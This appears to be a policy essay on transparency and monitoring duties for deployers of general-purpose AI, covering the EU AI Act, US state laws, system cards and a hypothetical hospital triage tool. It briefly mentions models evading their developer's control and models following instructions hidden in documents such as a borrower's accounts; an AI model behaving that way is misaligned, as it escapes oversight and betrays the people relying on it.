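In July 2025, independent experts completed a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency duties.

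The code comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, and the table summarises its fields. Developers give integrators the items in the middle column without being asked. Authorities can request most of those too, and only authorities can request the items in the right column.

| Subject | Integrators receive | Only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer's name; model and version names; release dates; any earlier models it is based on | Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic |
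| Design | General architecture; types and maximum size of inputs and outputs; approximate number of parameters | Design specifications; a more precise number of parameters (AI Office only) |
| Access | Ways to obtain the model; type of licence; any data or code supplied with it | Full list of distribution channels in the EU; the licence itself |
| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended or prohibited uses; kinds of system the model can be built into | None |
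| Integration | Technical means, hardware and software needed | None |
| Training process | None | Main stages of training; reasons for important design choices |
| Training data | Type of data; where it came from; how the developer cleaned and processed it | How the developer obtained and selected the data; amount; subjects, regions and languages covered; checks for unsuitable sources; measures against bias |
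| Computing and energy | None | Training time; computation and energy used in training; computation needed to run the model |

The division makes sense for details about computing and energy, which a hospital has little use for, but less so for training data. The hospital group would want to know whether the model had learned from medical text in the group's language and what the developer had done about bias. That information is in the right-hand column.

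The "intended uses" field is also of limited help. The form recommends an answer of about 200 words, and its examples include translation, data analysis and customer support. A developer can list prohibited uses instead of intended ones. Either answer would leave the hospital group unsure whether the developer had considered referral letters.

The form has no field for test results, but the integrator can ask for them. Under the code, part of which is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories promise to answer integrators' further questions, normally within 14 days, if the answers are necessary for understanding the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or for complying with the Act. An integrator could ask whether the developer had tested the model on medical letters in Dutch, and how it did. The answers may be more useful than the form, though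 a developer could refuse to reveal trade secrets.

Signatories must also update the documentation when they change a model and keep old versions of it for ten years, so an integrator could compare versions. The chapter does not oblige them to warn anyone before the change, so an integrator who wants advance notice still needs a contract.

The authorities' copy of the form is confidential, much like the master files the FDA has suggested for device makers. The code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form but does not require it.

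### The public summary of training data

The training summary is the only one of these documents that a developer must publish. It follows an official template with three parts. The first identifies the developer and model and gives the types and size of the training data. The second covers the sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. As PYMNTS explains, the developer must list the top 10% of scraped domain names by amount of data collected, or the top 5% if it is a small company. The third part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

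The summary is mainly for people who want to enforce their rights, such as a publisher who suspects a developer trained a model on its books. A hospital might find a medical website among the listed domains but could not tell from this how well the model reads a family doctor's letter.

Developers were slow to publish the summaries. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for them in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that was not labelled as a summary. They scored all five documents using 242 checks. Apertus, a family of models from Switzerland, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Where the template asks about public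 data, the Phi-4 document states that Microsoft follows the relevant laws on personal information.

Enforcement seems to have helped. By August, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that OpenAI was publishing summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that researchers in Dublin, including Blankvoort and Pandit, still had trouble finding them. They came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, on separate pages, and found OpenAI's on a general help page about the Act. The lab now counts 80 summaries on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page but criticises many as vague or incomplete.

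The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office's enforcement record is still too short to show whether the summaries will improve.

### The deployer's duties in high-risk uses

The EU Act also places duties directly on deployers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. One group, in Annex III, includes tools for screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness. Another, based on Annex I, covers AI in products such as medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

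The table applies the main duties in the European Commission's *Article 26* to a hypothetical hospital that buys a high-risk referral tool from a vendor.

| Duty | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | Use the tool only for adult referrals, if that is what the vendor specifies |
| Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Let a trained specialist overrule any proposed urgency level, and allow enough time to read the letter |
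| Make sure that input data under its control are relevant and representative | Check that scanned letters reach the tool complete |
| Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions | Run the checks that the vendor recommends and tell the vendor about problems |
| Suspend use if the system may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities | Go back to manual triage after finding that the tool misses sudden loss of vision |
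| Report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first and then to the authorities | Report a patient who lost her sight after the tool rated her letter too low |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Store each proposed level with the time and the version of the tool |

For Annex III systems that help make decisions about people, the deployer must also tell those people that it is using the system. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

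These duties are closer to what a deployer needs to do than anything in the developer's form, because they concern a particular system in a particular place. But several of them depend on the provider's instructions. If the provider recommends only a yearly check, a hospital can follow the instructions and still miss an error for months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the EU's existing governance rules for financial institutions, so the Act may add little to their monitoring.

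None of the duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The later date would apply to the referral tool if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The bank's memo tool would probably never be covered, because Annex III concerns credit for individuals and the memos are about companies.

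A private deployer may also be able to keep an older system outside these rules, because the Act applies to systems already on the market when the duties start only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing one version of a general-purpose model with the next counts as such a change, so a vendor that replaces the model every few months might bring its tool under the Act unintentionally.

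### When the deployer becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the much heavier duties of a provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Suppose an employer pays for a general chatbot to help staff write emails, and the recruitment team starts using it to rank applicants. The employer may then have become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for testing and documenting it. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warns in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems can be harder to discern, so an employer might not notice that its role has changed.

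The 2026 amendments, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, require the original provider to give such an employer technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where these are relevant to compliance. This is much closer to what a deployer needs than Annex XII is. However, the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and a chatbot company has a strong incentive to include that in its terms.

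That exception does not apply to a company that supplies a model for use inside someone else's high-risk system. Such a company must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. An integrator could use this agreement to ask for test results and notice of updates. Like the deployer duties, this requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

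*General-purpose AI models*, by the international law firm CMS, explains that modifying a model makes an organisation a model developer, with all the duties of Article 53, only if the modification is large enough. The Commission's guideline is a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which a hospital fine-tuning a model on its own letters is unlikely to approach.

### State laws on severe risks

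Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, and all three are mainly about severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, reports that the act has the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

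SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If a model led hospitals to underrate hundreds of urgent referral letters, the error could badly harm patients without meeting this definition. An auditor could also confirm that a developer followed its safety framework without testing the model on a referral letter or a loan file.

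A hospital may get more from a minor provision of SB 53. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report that includes the model's intended uses, general restrictions on use, supported languages and types of output. The report overlaps with what integrators receive under Annex XII, but anyone can read it. It does not measure how well the model performs a given job.

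A separate California law on training data took effect in January 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad descriptions that did not identify particular datasets.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado has made the main US attempt to give deployers duties across many sectors. Its 2024 AI Act covered important decisions about access to jobs, health care, education and housing, among other things. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's impact every year.

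The law never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to start. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps duties on disclosure and records. According to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, deployers must give notice before using the technology, keep records for three years and explain decisions in plain language. People can also have wrong information corrected and ask for a meaningful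 human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The right to an explanation serves the person affected better than New York City's hiring law does, but a deployer using a language model would find the explanation hard to produce, just like the reasons in a credit notice. The repeal removed the deployer requirement most like bank model validation. An employer can comply with the new law's notice and record-keeping duties without ever having checked whether its tool picks suitable people.

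The law also limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. If an employer ranks applicants with a general chatbot that the developer never offered for hiring, the employer may be solely liable. A careful employer therefore has a reason to get that use written into its contract, but the developer may refuse because agreeing could make it liable too.

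### What a system card answers

Developers also publish system cards, which are long reports on how they tested a model around its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a fairly informative example because it includes a section on health. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the table shows the kind of information such a card contains, not how today's models perform.

| A hospital's or bank's question | Answer in the card |
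|---|---|
| What did the model learn from? | Broad categories, such as public internet data, data from partners and material from users |
| How often does it get facts wrong? | Error rates on prompts typical of ChatGPT use |
| Can instructions hidden in a document mislead it? | Results of tests with such attacks |
| Can it discuss health reliably? | Scores on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors |
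| Does it treat groups of people differently? | Results on a general test of social stereotypes |
| How often would it rate an urgent referral letter too low? | None |
| How often would it leave a lawsuit out of a credit memo? | None |
| How long will this version remain available? | None |

The card would help the hospital group choose which models to try. A model that scored badly on health conversations would be a poor candidate for triage, and a bank should worry about one that follows instructions hidden in a borrower's accounts. But the scores come from OpenAI's own prompts and test cases, so deployers cannot use them to answer the questions about the letter or the memo.

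### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford University, compares how much developers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) called a significant decline. Part of the drop may have come from changes in the index, which used new criteria and included several companies for the first time.

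IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that both companies with a score of 14 shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduced those risks. Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the others on questions about how they built their models. This may be because business customers demand more documentation, which would be encouraging for hospitals and banks, but four companies are too few to be sure.

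The scores are already somewhat old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* covers models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which the companies released before the EU began enforcing its rules. Some developers have since published training summaries and might score higher today. Even updated scores would measure how much a company discloses, so a hospital that chose the highest-scoring developer would know more about the model, but not whether it was the best one for reading referral letters.

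## Which disclosures a deployer of a general-purpose model could make

Model developers' documents do not show how well a model does a particular job, so a deployer that wants a full description of its tool must write much of that description itself. The hospital group could start from the 31 source attributes. Despite the repeal, they are a thorough set of questions to ask about a predictive tool, including one a hospital built itself.

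At least two records vendors have already applied the list to tools built on language models. Enterprise Health's *Ozwell pDSI Source Attributes* covers a product that uses models from OpenAI and other companies. For the item on how the developer selected its training data, the vendor links to a paper on GPT-4 and adds that specific details "aren't fully disclosed". Elation Health's *Decision Support Interventions Regulatory Documentation* describes a tool that drafts visit notes, and states that the company "does not control the LLM training data". Both answers seem candid, but neither helps a hospital much, because the rule required the information from companies that didn't have it.

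### What one description can cover

A sepsis score is a single piece of software with a version number. The referral tool has several parts, and different people can change them. Suppose the tool also looks up the clinic's referral criteria before it answers. Its output then depends on:

- the model version, which the developer can replace
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that IT staff wrote and can edit
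- the retrieved documents, in this case the criteria, which the clinic's doctors revise
- any tools, meaning other software the model can operate, such as the appointment system
- the settings, such as the maximum length of a letter and the "temperature", which controls how much the output varies.

If the rheumatologists decide to see patients after four weeks of swollen joints instead of six, the same model with the same prompt should propose different urgency levels. If IT staff reduce the maximum input length to save money, the model may not receive the last line of a long letter, where the family doctor mentioned a loss of vision. If they connect the model to the appointment system, a wrong proposal can lead to a wrong booking before anyone reads it.

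A description is therefore accurate only for one use of the model with one combination of parts. The hospital could number each combination as a separate configuration. With two new model versions a year, a prompt edit every month and four revisions of the criteria, the tool could have 18 configurations in a year, and a card would be out of date after about three weeks on average.

*Policy Cards* (2025) makes a similar point about AI agents, which can behave differently on the same model if their operating constraints differ. It proposes a machine-readable record of what an agent may, must and must not do in a particular deployment. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) argues that existing cards leave out the knowledge a system applies to each case. The referral tool gets some of that knowledge from the clinic's criteria, and the hospital can attach that document, but it can't attach what the model learned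 about arthritis in training.

### The nine groups, filled in

The entries below describe a tool for letters to the group's rheumatology and eye clinics. The details are invented.

| Group | Example entry | Who has the information | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | "The group's IT department built the tool on an outside developer's model and paid for it from its own budget. It produces a summary and recommends one of five urgency levels." | Hospital group | Correct, apart from the model's name or version |
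| Purpose | "For letters referring adults to the two clinics. A specialist reads every letter and sets the level." | Hospital group | Correct |
| Out-of-scope use | "Not for children, photographs or patients' own messages. The tool can miss a symptom that appears late in a long letter." | Hospital group for cautions; model developer for many known risks | Cautions correct; risks need another check |
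| Development and inputs | "The developer describes its training data only in broad terms. The tool receives the whole letter, which may mention age, sex, ethnicity or disability." | Model developer for training data; hospital group for inputs | Training data may differ; inputs the same |
| Fairness process | "Staff changed only the patient's sex or ethnicity in 200 letters. A doctor reviewed every change in urgency." | Hospital group; model developer for its own work on bias | Method usable; results out of date |
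| External validation | "The group's data team tested the tool on 800 past letters, 160 of them urgent. Nobody outside the group has tested it." | Hospital group | Test letters usable; test needs repeating |
| Performance measures | "The tool rated eight of the 160 urgent letters too low. No study has measured its effect on patients' health." | Hospital group | Out of date |
| Maintenance | "Specialists recheck a sample of letters every month. In the latest sample, the tool rated one of 60 too low." | Hospital group | Plan usable; results out of date |
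| Update schedule | "IT staff review the prompt every three months. The developer will keep this model version available until June 2027." | Hospital group for the prompt; model developer for the model | Needs a new date |

Of the 31 items, nine carry over unchanged and 13 carry over if the hospital writes them about its own use of the model. Four require information from the model developer, and five lose their meaning for a general-purpose model. Some items could reasonably belong in a different group, because the hospital and the developer each have part of the answer.

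### Items that carry over unchanged

The nine items are the tool's supplier, its funding, the value and type of its output, the four items about its purpose, and the uses that call for caution. They describe what the tool does, so most of the entries would stay the same if the hospital replaced the language model with a set of fixed rules.

The supplier entry needs to name both the model's vendor and the integrator. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out questions for documenting hiring systems under the EU's AI Act. The questions cover the model's vendor, name and version, and how the integrator configured or modified it. Without those details, a hospital that hears about a fault in one version of a model can't tell which of its tools are affected.

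Disclosing the funding may seem trivial when the hospital paid for the referral tool itself. If a contractor ran the tool and received a bonus for reducing the number of urgent appointments, the specialists would need to know. Nonalgorithmic points out a similar arrangement in WISeR, the Medicare pilot on approving treatments, where vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials.

The tool's role in decisions determines how much evidence it needs. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) classes referral prioritisation as an intermediate risk that requires local validation, clear sources and a rule for passing uncertain cases to a person, and autonomous triage as a higher risk that requires stronger evidence. The hospital's tool could move from the intermediate to the higher risk class without any technical change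 if specialists stopped reading the letters. An entry such as "a specialist reads every letter" is therefore more useful than "supports clinicians", because someone can check whether it is still true.

Cautions should be equally specific. Enterprise Health warns against using its product "as a substitute for human health literacy", which gives a doctor little to act on. *LITMUS* (2026) proposes software for finding more specific risks. It takes a description of a use, lists relevant risks from a fixed set and retrieves documents that support or contradict each one. This could give the hospital a good first checklist, but it would not find a local problem, such as an abbreviation that only one group of family doctors uses.

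### Items that must describe the use

These 13 items cover the fairness process, external validation, results on outside data, studies of patient outcomes, and maintenance. A hospital could fill in several of them with the model developer's benchmark scores, but readers would then learn very little about the referral tool.

Patil and colleagues separate two kinds of evaluation. Tests against a fixed set of questions can show whether a model's answers are plausible. To learn whether the answers help patients, researchers have to compare usual care with care from clinicians who use the model. The hospital's test on 800 letters falls between the two. It uses real letters and the real prompt, but it doesn't show what specialists do with the proposals.

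The team needs to test the tool on letters that staff did not use while writing the prompt. If staff adjust the wording until the tool gets 100 letters right, a perfect score on those 100 doesn't show how well it will handle others. Even a test on separate letters leaves a lot of uncertainty. Eight errors in 160 urgent letters is a rate of 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. For a hospital that receives 2,000 urgent letters a year, that means errors affecting between 40 and 200 patients, and the entry should give the range.

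Fairness is even harder to measure, because each group of patients is smaller. Suppose the tool underrated four of 84 urgent letters about women and four of 76 about men, which is almost the same rate, but also underrated two of the 15 urgent letters about patients who needed an interpreter. This higher rate could be due to chance or a serious fault, because 15 letters are too few to tell. The entry should give the numbers and state that the hospital is collecting more letters.

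The 2023 list distinguished tests on outside data from tests on a hospital's own data. With a general-purpose model this distinction largely disappears, because the developer presumably never had the hospital's letters. An independent test is also harder to arrange, because another hospital would have different criteria and need to change the prompt, so it would be testing a different configuration. A good result there would suggest that the approach works, but the group would still need to run its own test.

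Outcome studies don't transfer easily from one task to another either. According to Patil and colleagues, randomised studies found that access to GPT-4 did not automatically improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, but a related trial found an improvement on questions about managing patients. If one model's effect varies this much with the task, the hospital can't cite a study of diagnosis as evidence for its referral tool.

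### Items that need the model developer

Only the developer knows how it selected the training data, how often it will update the model and how quickly it corrects faults. It also hears from many customers, so it knows of risks that a single hospital might take years to discover.

A vague answer on training data probably matters less for this tool than for a sepsis score, because the hospital can test the model on its own letters. It is still useful to know how much medical text in the language of the letters the developer used. If there was little, the hospital should run a larger test before relying on the tool.

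Disclosing known limitations is more useful, provided the deployer specifies which model version they apply to. Enterprise Health discloses that "some models" have no knowledge of anything after 31 May 2024. That would matter to a specialist whose patient takes a newer drug, but she can't tell whether the limitation applies to the model she is using.

The most valuable disclosure may be the date on which the developer will withdraw a model version. EU law doesn't guarantee deployers advance notice of a withdrawal. If a hospital needs three weeks to retest its triage tool with a new model, 60 days' notice is enough. With a week's notice, it has to switch to an untested model or go back to triage by hand.

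### Items that lose their meaning

One item was about which of the nine personal and social variables a tool uses. The referral tool reads whole letters, so the hospital could instead disclose which documents the tool receives and what it produced when staff changed only the patient's ethnicity.

Two more items cover how well the training data represent different patient groups and how relevant the data are to the setting. Both make sense for a model trained on hospital records, but a general-purpose model learns from a vast mixture of text that doesn't correspond to any patient population. The hospital can apply both items to its test letters instead. If patients over 80 account for 20% of real referrals but only 5% of the test letters, the results are a weak guide to how the tool handles their referrals.

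The remaining two items are validity and fairness, measured on test data from the same source as the training data. A general-purpose model's training text contains no agreed urgency levels for a hospital's patients, so the hospital's own test has to replace both measurements.

### A record for the hospital group

Patil and colleagues list the minimum that a report on a clinical language model should specify, including the version, dates of use, prompt, retrieved sources, settings, type of patients and known failures. If a commercial developer does not reveal exactly which model is running, Patil and colleagues advise recording the developer's own version label, the dates and any changes it announces, and saving examples of the output where possible.

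A record for the referral tool could follow that advice and add what the tool is allowed to do, as *Policy Cards* suggests. The last column shows who needs each part. The details are again invented.

| Part | Example | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adult referral letters to two clinics; a specialist sets the level | Everyone who works with the tool |
| Caution | "Read long letters to the end. The tool has missed symptoms there." | Specialists, on the triage screen |
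| Configuration 14 | In use since 3 November 2026; developer's version label; prompt 9; criteria of 1 October; temperature 0 | IT staff; anyone investigating an error |
| Permissions | May read the letter and the criteria; may not open other records, book appointments or contact patients | IT staff and safety committee |
| Test results | Eight of 160 urgent letters rated too low; results by sex, age and need for an interpreter | Committee that approves the tool |
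| Information from the developer | Known failures; description of training data; withdrawal date; unanswered questions | Purchasing staff and safety committee |
| Saved examples | 50 letters with the tool's output, for comparison after each change | IT staff |
| Patient notice | "A computer program suggests how soon we should see you. A specialist reads your letter and decides." | Patients |

The hospital should also store the configuration number with every proposal. Suppose a patient complains in November about a letter that the tool rated in March. By then the hospital may have changed the prompt twice and the model once. Without the number, an investigator would test the current tool, find that it handles the letter correctly and wrongly conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

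Software can prepare much of the disclosure. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes a system that automatically fills in a template from stored data and can produce internal and public versions. For the referral tool, the public version could leave out the prompt and the developer's confidential answers. Automation would keep version numbers and dates current, but someone would still have to run the test and judge whether 5% is acceptable.

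Hospitals also have many templates to choose from. Anyone may copy or change the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* if they credit Duke. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the technical documents that the EU Act requires. *PASTA* (2026) calls the available documentation fragmented, because different organisations document different phases of a system's life and existing templates emphasise technical capabilities over legal obligations. The hospital would do better to keep one record and extract what each reader needs, because separate cards could contradict each other.

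### Readers who would act on it

In the dispute over the repeal, ONC stressed that clinicians had little time to read the attributes. Like some commenters, The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* replies that the main readers were hospital committees and purchasing staff.

ONC's observation about clinicians and the essay's reply can both be right. A specialist sorting 40 letters has no use for a paragraph on training data, but one line on the triage screen might lead her to read a long letter to the end. The approval committee needs the numbers and the test method because it can refuse the tool or restrict it to one clinic. IT staff need exact version labels, which would mean nothing to a patient.

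*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) suggests using focus groups and workshops to learn what different readers need from a document about a use of AI. The hospital could show its draft notice to a few patients and ask what they would do after reading it. If they all believed a computer had made the decision, staff would need to rewrite the notice.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that the information the provider of a high-risk system gives a deployer under the EU Act could help the deployer explain a decision to the person affected. The patient facing a six-month wait would need to know which facts in her letter led to the low level, so that she could correct a mistake. The hospital would have to prepare that explanation from her letter and the clinic's criteria, since no document from the model developer could contain it.

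### Contract, confidential filing or public duty

The hospital can write most of the record itself, and the quickest way to get the rest from the model developer is through a contract. A contract can also cover matters that no general rule would include, such as keeping a version available until the hospital has finished a test. Elation Health already relies on contracts that require its AI suppliers to document the "underlying logic and reasoning" of their models. That clause may be of little use with a language model, because no one can fully explain why it produced a particular sentence. A hospital would gain more from clauses that require 90 days' notice of a withdrawal, prompt warning of newly discovered faults and answers to questions about specific tests.

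Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, and contracts also duplicate work. If 300 hospitals each send a developer the same 20 questions, the developer's staff have to give 6,000 answers, when they could post 20 on one public page.

A developer might disclose more in a confidential filing, like the master files the FDA has suggested, than in a public document. But the filing helps only if a regulator reviews the finished tool. Unless the hospital had to submit the referral tool it built to the FDA, no one would consult the file, and the hospital might still assume that someone had checked the model for that purpose.

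A duty to disclose publicly would help small hospitals most and would let researchers compare developers. The Regulatory Review proposes that the source attributes be machine-readable, versioned and available through a standard API, so that hospital committees, insurers and accreditors can check them continuously. It would place the cost on "the developer who controls the model". The proposal is strong for a sepsis score. For tools built on a general-purpose model, lawmakers would have to split the duty, because otherwise a records vendor would again have to describe training data it has never seen.

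Opponents of a public duty also have a point, because a law can much more easily make a developer publish an entry than make that entry informative. Companies write public documents cautiously, as the vague summaries of training data in Europe suggest.

The best way to disclose information depends on what it is. A duty to publish suits facts that are the same for every customer and easy to verify, such as version labels, withdrawal dates, supported languages and known faults. Contracts are better for help with a customer's particular use. Confidential filing with a regulator suits trade secrets, as long as the regulator will read them in connection with an actual product.

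The hospital could also publish its own test results, which would help other hospitals and let patients see how often the tool makes mistakes. However, a duty to publish could discourage hospitals from looking for errors, much as some New York employers paid for bias audits and then kept the results private. A hospital could share its results in confidence with other hospitals that use the same model, perhaps through a patient safety organisation, and publish a shorter summary. Patients would see less detail, but the hospital would have less reason to avoid a test that might turn out badly.

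## Which monitoring duties a deployer could carry out

The test results in the hospital group's record describe the referral tool as it was on the day of the test, so someone needs to keep checking whether they are still accurate. Nonalgorithmic argues that with the repeal of ONC's rule, "monitoring becomes local work". The sector rules contain five kinds of monitoring duty, and the hospital could carry out at least part of each.

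| Duty | Where it comes from | What the hospital could do | What it needs from the model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance checks | Bank guidance; ONC's maintenance items | Have specialists recheck a sample of letters | Nothing |
| Drift detection | Bank guidance; the FDA's 2026 paper | Track the share of letters at each urgency level | A label showing which version answered |
| Testing of changes | FDA change control plans; bank guidance | Run the old and new versions on the same saved letters | Notice, and access to both versions at once |
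| Incident reports | Device reporting rules; EU AI Act | Trace patients who waited too long | Warnings about faults that other customers found |
| Records of overrides | Bank guidance | Log every proposal that a specialist changes | Nothing |

### What counts as an error in free text

A hospital can judge a sepsis score within days, because the patient either develops sepsis or doesn't. The referral tool produces a summary and one of five urgency levels. Specialists often disagree about the level, so a specialist who prefers a neighbouring one hasn't necessarily found a mistake. The hospital could count only the differences that matter to a patient, such as a three-month wait for someone who needs an appointment within a week.

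Two good summaries of the same letter may share almost no sentences, so software can't mark them by comparing their wording with a reference summary. Reviewers need to check specifically whether the summary mentions every symptom that the clinic's criteria treat as urgent, and whether it states anything that isn't in the letter. The hospital should also have two doctors mark the same 50 summaries. If they disagree about five, their disagreement rate is 10%, which is larger than an error rate of 2% or 4%.

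Deployers learn of outcomes late or not at all. A patient whose letter was assigned too low an urgency level may end up in another hospital's emergency department, and nothing in the group's records will link her visit to the tool. Insurers do answer appeal letters, usually weeks later, but a letter that exaggerates the patient's symptoms may succeed more often than an accurate one. A hospital that monitored only the success rate could therefore end up favoring exaggerated letters.

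### How many outputs to check

Suppose 2% of the tool's outputs contain a serious error, and the hospital wants to know if the rate doubles to 4%. A monthly sample of 60 letters is far too small, because the expected number of errors rises only from 1.2 to 2.4. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of outputs, n, that reviewers must check in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

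Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one. The figure 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that the comparison gives a false alarm one time in 20 if nothing has changed. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that it detects a real doubling four times out of five. For 2% and 4%, the result is:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 = 1,137

The hospital therefore needs about 1,140 checked outputs from before the suspected change and the same number from after it. At four minutes each, checking them would take 76 hours of a doctor's time per period. If the hospital used the model for twenty jobs, each with its own prompt, it would need about 22,700 outputs and 1,500 hours per period. Doing this every quarter would occupy about three full-time doctors. Few hospitals could spare them, and Conteh and colleagues list unequal capacity for governance as one of four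 critical gaps in US hospitals' oversight of AI.

Errors on urgent letters matter most and take the longest to measure. With 2,000 urgent letters a year, the group would need almost seven months to collect 1,140. The second period would take just as long, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

The hospital can reduce the work by accepting less certainty about less important uses. The table shows one way to divide the twenty jobs.

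| Priority | Uses | Rise in error rate to detect | Outputs per use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as referral triage | 2 | 2% to 4% | 1,137 | 2,274 |
| Middle, such as discharge instructions that a nurse edits | 6 | 2% to 6% | 373 | 2,238 |
| Lowest, such as notes of staff meetings | 12 | Gross failures only | 50 | 600 |
| All | 20 | | | 5,112 |

This is less than a quarter of the original number, so the checks on discharge instructions would probably miss a doubling from 2% to 4%. Someone senior should judge whether that is acceptable.

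### Graders that are themselves models

A language model can check many more outputs than doctors can. The hospital could give a second model each letter together with its summary and have it flag missing symptoms. Imagine that the group receives 10,000 letters a year and that 200 outputs contain a serious error. The grader catches 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the good outputs:

- errors flagged: 90% of 200 = 180
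- good outputs flagged: 5% of 9,800 = 490
- total flagged: 670, or 6.7% of all outputs

Doctors who read those 670 letters would find 180 of the 200 errors in about 45 hours. Reading all 10,000 would take them 667 hours, so the grader greatly reduces the time they need to find most of the errors.

The grader is much less reliable for measuring the error rate. If the rate doubled to 4%, the grader would flag 8.4% of outputs. But if the tool stayed the same and the grader began flagging 7% of good outputs instead of 5%, the total would rise to 8.7%. From the flags alone, the hospital couldn't tell whether the tool had become worse or the grader stricter. It should keep the grader on a fixed version and retest it after any change. Doctors should also read a random sample of the unflagged outputs, which contain the 20 errors the grader missed.

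The evidence on graders is only partly encouraging. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the model grading its HealthBench test agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. However, that model used criteria that doctors had written for each conversation, and referral letters come without such criteria. Researchers who used GPT-4 to judge chatbots' answers in 2023 found that it often agreed with people but tended to favour longer answers and could change its choice when the order of the answers was swapped.

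Nobody seems to have published a test of model graders on referral letters, so the hospital would have to run one. A random set of 500 outputs would contain only about ten serious errors, too few to show what share of them the grader misses. Staff could add more errors by deleting a symptom from correct summaries. The grader should preferably come from a different developer than the tool's model. If both overlook symptoms near the end of a long letter, the grader will approve the errors that worry the specialists.

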